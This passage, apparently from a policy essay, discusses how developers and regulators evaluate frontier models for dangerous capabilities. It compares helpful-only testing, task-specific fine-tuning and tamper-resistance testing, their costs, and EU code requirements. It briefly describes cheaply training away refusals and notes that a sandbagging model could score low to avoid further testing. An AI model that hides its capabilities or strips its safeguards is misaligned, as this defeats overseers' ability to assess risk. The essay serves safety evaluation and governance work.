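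Under its governance framework, OpenAI sensibly treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. It adds a safety margin, and has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. This partly makes up for weak elicitation, since a developer that knows its tests are incomplete can act as if the score were higher.

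According to the framework, some evaluations can also help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A lower bound on capability isn't enough for that. OpenAI would also need to estimate the margin, meaning how much further a determined user could get, and fine-tuning is one of the few ways to do so. The framework also states that OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. This meets part of METR's request in the gpt-oss review.

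### Naming a method or naming a result

A rule can specify a method, such as "fine-tune the model on the dangerous task", or a result, such as "match what a realistic attacker could elicit". NIST's draft recommends both. The EU code requires the result and gives methods as examples.

Naming a method is useful mainly because others can check whether the developer used it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers with Appendix 3.2. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it first notes that Anthropic adjusted the amount of computation in its hacking and weapons tests, which is a method on the code's list. An outsider can look for a method like this in a published report, but it is much harder to establish whether Anthropic's testers did as well as a real attacker would.

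Requiring fine-tuning before release would also prevent companies from postponing it indefinitely, which they can do under a promise to use "appropriate" elicitation. The former evaluator who commented on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* was still waiting for fine-tuning almost three years after colleagues had said it would come.

Yet a developer could train for an hour on poor data, find no improvement and truthfully report that it had complied. To prevent this, the rule would need a standard for the data and a minimum budget, which would soon become outdated as computing gets cheaper. Even with serious effort, fine-tuning may be the wrong method. It barely improved gpt-oss's hacking, whereas better tools alone greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's, so a rule that named only fine-tuning would have directed most of the effort to the less useful method.

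A standard that names a result avoids this because the developer has to use whatever methods work, and has to do more when the model becomes easier to attack. It also treats open and closed models differently without separate rules. But its strictness depends on how capable an attacker the developer assumes, and a company that wants to publish its weights has an incentive to assume a weak one.

The EU code shows how regulators could reduce this problem. In its rules on protecting models from theft, European Commission guidance defines non-state attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for attacks. There is no such definition for elicitation. Someone retraining a model for biology needs different skills, but regulators could use the same format to specify the attacker's expertise,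 time, computing budget, data and starting access, and revise the numbers regularly. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss already described its attacker in much this way.

Regulators can also check a result more easily than the public can. Signatories to the code must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including results and strategies, and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The published summary can be much less detailed and omit sensitive material. The AI Office could compare the testers' budget and methods with those of the assumed attacker even when outsiders could not.

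The most workable rule would probably require a result and name a default method of achieving it for each kind of access to the model. A developer publishing weights would have to fine-tune on the dangerous task unless it gave evidence that an attacker would gain nothing from doing so. Changing "such as" to "including" in Appendix 3.2 would go too far, because under the code's glossary it would make fine-tuning a minimum requirement for every covered model, even one that nobody outside the company could train.

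A method is easier to prescribe for helpful-only testing, because a developer either has a version of the model that almost never refuses or doesn't. Regulators could define "almost never" by setting a maximum refusal rate. Removing "if it exists" from Appendix 3.4 and requiring developers to create such a version would close the code's clearest gap.

Any rule that makes helpful-only testing compulsory should also require containment. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models in the Hugging Face breach were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their hacking ability fully. The EU code already directs signatories to consider the security risks of giving evaluators greater access. The rule would need to apply the same care to the developer's own tests, including how the developer isolates the model and who can stop a test that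 goes wrong.

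## The cost of these tests and proposals to limit who must run them

The three proposed requirements would cost developers very different amounts. A small set of examples is enough to make a helpful-only model, which developers can then use for every test. Task-specific fine-tuning needs new data, and sometimes new experts, for each dangerous skill. Tamper-resistance testing takes many training runs.

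| Cost | Helpful-only testing | Task-specific fine-tuning | Tamper-resistance testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A short training run and a second round of tests | A longer run for each skill and another round of tests | Many runs, with tests at intervals during each |
| Specialist data | Very little | A set for each skill | Whatever a realistic attacker could obtain |
| Expert baselines | No new ones | New ones if training uses up existing questions | No new ones |
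| Staff time | Checking for leftover refusals and lost ability | Building data, adjusting the training, reading failed attempts | Choosing attacks and finding their best settings |
| Secure handling | One model that never refuses | A model trained to be good at something dangerous | Many altered copies |
| Repetition | For each new model | For each new model and skill | For each new model or safeguard |

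### Why removing refusals is cheap

A model's tendency to refuse is general, so a little training can change it across many subjects. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes removing the safeguards of Llama models by training them on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Nobody has to check those answers for scientific accuracy, because the training only has to teach the model to comply.

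A sound helpful-only test costs more than the $500 it took to remove most of Kimi K2.5's refusals, because the developer also has to check the new version for side effects and rerun the dangerous capability tests. For long tasks, rerunning the tests may be the larger expense. In an example protocol for testing how well models act on their own, METR (2024) recommends giving a model computing worth at least twice the human labour that a task requires. If a task takes a person 32 hours at an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the minimum allowance is $6,400 per attempt. Five attempts at that allowance would cost up to $32,000 for each version of the model tested.

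### What makes task-specific fine-tuning expensive

Wallace and colleagues give no total cost for their study of gpt-oss, but they describe some of the work it required. The biology training used four public sets of test questions, so OpenAI could no longer use those sets to measure the trained model fairly. It also used internal datasets, including one that OpenAI had created with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. For TroubleshootingBench, biologists submitted more than 100 laboratory protocols with three questions about each, and OpenAI used 52 of the protocols. Setting the human baseline took 12 more experts.

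OpenAI can reuse that baseline for later models, at least until the models become too capable for the test or someone trains a model on the questions. The first study in a field should therefore cost the most. Testing for hacking also takes less expert labour than testing for biology, since public competitions supply the puzzles and a program can check the answers. OpenAI did not collect a human baseline for hacking.

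The closest published price for biology data is $200,000 or more, which paid for both the papers used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments and thousands of test questions. In 2024, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete its recommended elicitation within a month. It warned that the work was labour-intensive, because people have to find out why the model failed and whether a little more effort would fix the problem. METR aimed for its whole autonomy evaluation, of which fine-tuning is only one part, to cost a few million dollars.

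A month of fine-tuning is a long time when developers release models so often. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a leading model in September 2026 and another in November. Fine-tuning each model for that long would take up almost half the time between releases, unless the developer started on an unfinished version. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it tested shortly before the final version was ready.

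### What an attacker spends and what a tester spends

People often confuse the cost of an attack with the cost of a test. The seven-figure budget in the gpt-oss study is what OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend on computing, and doesn't show what OpenAI spent. According to *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, teaching a pre-trained model to follow instructions takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, about 270 to 1,400 times as much as the paper's harmful fine-tuning attacks. Those attacks took roughly two GPU-hours, or about $6 at the rental price of $3 an hour assumed earlier. The larger figure is easy to misread; it is the computing an attacker saves by starting from a model that someone else has already trained to follow instructions.

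A tester who wants to know how much training a safeguard survives has to keep training and measuring the model, while an attacker can stop as soon as one version works. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of how such defences wear down, used 96 training runs of 3,375 steps each, or 324,000 steps in total. It tested 2,016 saved versions, each on 1,000 harmful prompts and 600 questions about general ability, for a total of more than three million responses. By contrast, the earlier attacks cited in *Token Buncher* typically used no more than 250 steps when retraining the whole model.

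*A Few Steps Further* gives no total for computing time, and a developer with one safeguard to test would need fewer runs. But the difference in scale shows why a test can be expensive even when the attack is cheap. In task-specific fine-tuning, the developer has some advantages over the attacker because it already has the engineers, the training software and much of the data.

### The danger of building a worst-case model

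A developer that trains a model to be as dangerous as possible must then protect it from theft. Bowen and colleagues note that companies usually keep even models without safety training private for this reason. A thief who could have removed the refusals without help would still gain roughly F − H, the benefit of the developer's task-specific fine-tuning.

By that measure, losing the version of gpt-oss trained for hacking would have mattered little, because the training barely improved it. But a developer finds this out only after building the model, so it should secure every such model as if the training had worked. Such a model may also cause harm even if no one steals it, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

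OpenAI kept the fine-tuned gpt-oss weights private and published its method only in outline. Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the help it might give attackers. That seems right for removing refusals, which outside researchers had already shown how to do. But readers can't tell from an outline whether the training was any good. OpenAI partly solved this by showing METR more detail under a nondisclosure agreement.

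Outside testers create further risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Leaked training data or methods of bypassing safeguards could also help attackers. The researchers recommend keeping the weights on the developer's servers and giving evaluators access through an interface, with expiring accounts and logs of what each person did. They think such measures can probably manage the risk, but some companies lack the staff time and experience to set them up.

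Deleting the fine-tuned weights after the test would make the result harder to check. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have lasting access to the same version so that others can repeat the tests. A developer could compromise by keeping an encrypted copy offline for a fixed period.

### Fine-tuning only near a threshold or before publication

One way to limit the cost is to require helpful-only testing for every frontier model, and task-specific fine-tuning only if the model scores close to a capability threshold or the developer plans to publish the weights. Several organisations have proposed parts of this. OpenAI's 2025 framework matches the testing effort to the access attackers are expected to have. METR suggested developing cheaper approximations of its tests and using the full versions only when the stakes are highest. Charnock and colleagues would let outside evaluators fine-tune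 a model after a significant jump in capability, but only prompt it after a minor update.

The EU code already allows lighter tests at set points during development. According to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, it still requires a full assessment before release, but the developer doesn't have to repeat parts that remain valid.

It is difficult to decide what counts as close. In the earlier invented example, the helpful-only model scored 50, the threshold was 60 and fine-tuning raised the score to 70. A rule that required fine-tuning only within five points of the threshold would have exempted this model. The range has to be at least as wide as the largest gain fine-tuning is likely to produce. To estimate that gain, developers would need to fine-tune some models well below the threshold. A sandbagging model might also score low enough to avoid the second test.

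Any fixed cut-off will also become outdated. METR's 2024 protocol treated a model as unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe if its "horizon", roughly the length of task it could handle, was under one hour of human work. Current AI agents can handle much longer tasks, so this cut-off would no longer exempt any frontier model.

Publishing the weights is a much clearer trigger for requiring fine-tuning tests, because it doesn't depend on a score. But this trigger would not cover theft, so a company with weak security should have to run these tests on its closed models too.

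### Testing one model per family

OpenAI tested only the larger of its two gpt-oss models, reasoning that it was the more capable. If two models were trained similarly, the larger one's score is a reasonable upper limit for the smaller one's. Thinking Machines was more cautious and made helpful-only versions of both Inkling and Inkling-Small.

The EU code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models follows similar reasoning. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code also exempts signatories from publishing summaries for these models.

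Testing only the largest model in a family could miss risks from a smaller one that had extra training in biology or hacking, or was much easier for an attacker to run. The approach is even less reliable across successive versions, because a new version may have different training and better skills. Developers could reasonably test only the largest model in each generation if they repeat the test when the training changes substantially.

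### Adding a safety margin instead of fine-tuning

A developer could also skip fine-tuning and act as if its model had scored higher. METR's protocol includes such an adjustment. To estimate how large it should be, METR (2024) tested agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 tasks. OpenAI's further training of the base model raised a simple GPT-4 agent's success rate by 26 percentage points, from about 5%. METR's improvements, including better tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step, added another 8 points, which was within the margin of error.

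With a threshold of 60, an 8-point margin means acting at 52 and a 26-point margin means acting at 34, so a model that scored 45 would pass only with the smaller margin. The smaller margin seems more appropriate for a finished model, since the 26 points came from training that finished models have already had.

METR gives reasons to doubt both figures. It could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's service, and the tasks were not specifically dangerous, so skills that OpenAI had not trained might have had more room to improve. But METR had picked some tasks because a GPT-4 agent had already succeeded at them, which may have exaggerated the gains. Neither margin would have covered the 66-point jump that Project Naptime's tools produced.

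A margin wide enough for such cases would hold back many harmless models. A better rule would set a large default margin and let developers reduce it by showing that serious fine-tuning produced only a small gain. This would give developers a reason to fine-tune their models well, though regulators would have to check that a small gain wasn't due to poor fine-tuning.

### Offering hosted fine-tuning before publishing the weights

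Thinking Machines treats hosted fine-tuning as a stage before open weights. The company accepts that hosted fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than prompting alone, and would give vetted defenders access to it so they can build protective tools.

The Centre for Future Generations recommends restricting some models to vetted researchers or closed environments, following the example of biomedical databases, and warns that running such schemes takes continuing investment. The EU code also lists gradual access as an example of a safeguard, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

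Screening customers' models can be inexpensive. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent examined the training data and questioned the resulting model for about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself. More thorough audits would cost more. As a hypothetical example, if a service ran 10,000 jobs a month and the agent wrongly flagged 1% of them, the service would pay about $10,000 a month for screening and staff would have 100 innocent customers to review.

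However, customers' behaviour is a poor substitute for a worst-case test. Most customers have no reason to train a model to help with biological weapons, and an attacker who expects the weights to become public can wait for their release. The developer should do its own fine-tuning before opening the service, then use what it learns from customers to decide whether to go further.

### Shared facilities for small developers

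The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the law's computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. The code encourages companies to share testing methods and infrastructure, and says that small firms should have simpler ways to comply.

Sharing would help most with specialist data. If 20 developers each needed a $200,000 biology dataset, they would spend $4 million buying it separately, while a shared facility could buy it once. Government institutes could run the facility, and the Centre for Future Generations suggests that they work with security agencies that have access to classified information. For helpful-only testing, small developers can already use FAR.AI's free toolkit. Thinking Machines also plans grants for safety research on its fine-tuning service.

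Such a facility would be an attractive target for thieves, because it would hold both the dangerous training data and the models trained on it. It could also delay releases if many developers needed it at once. Some governments may not want to provide one, because the Centre for Future Generations found that national AI institutes had quite different priorities.

Exempting small companies altogether would be riskier than helping them comply. A small company can train a powerful open-weight model further on biology and publish the result, which would be as dangerous as if a large company had done it.
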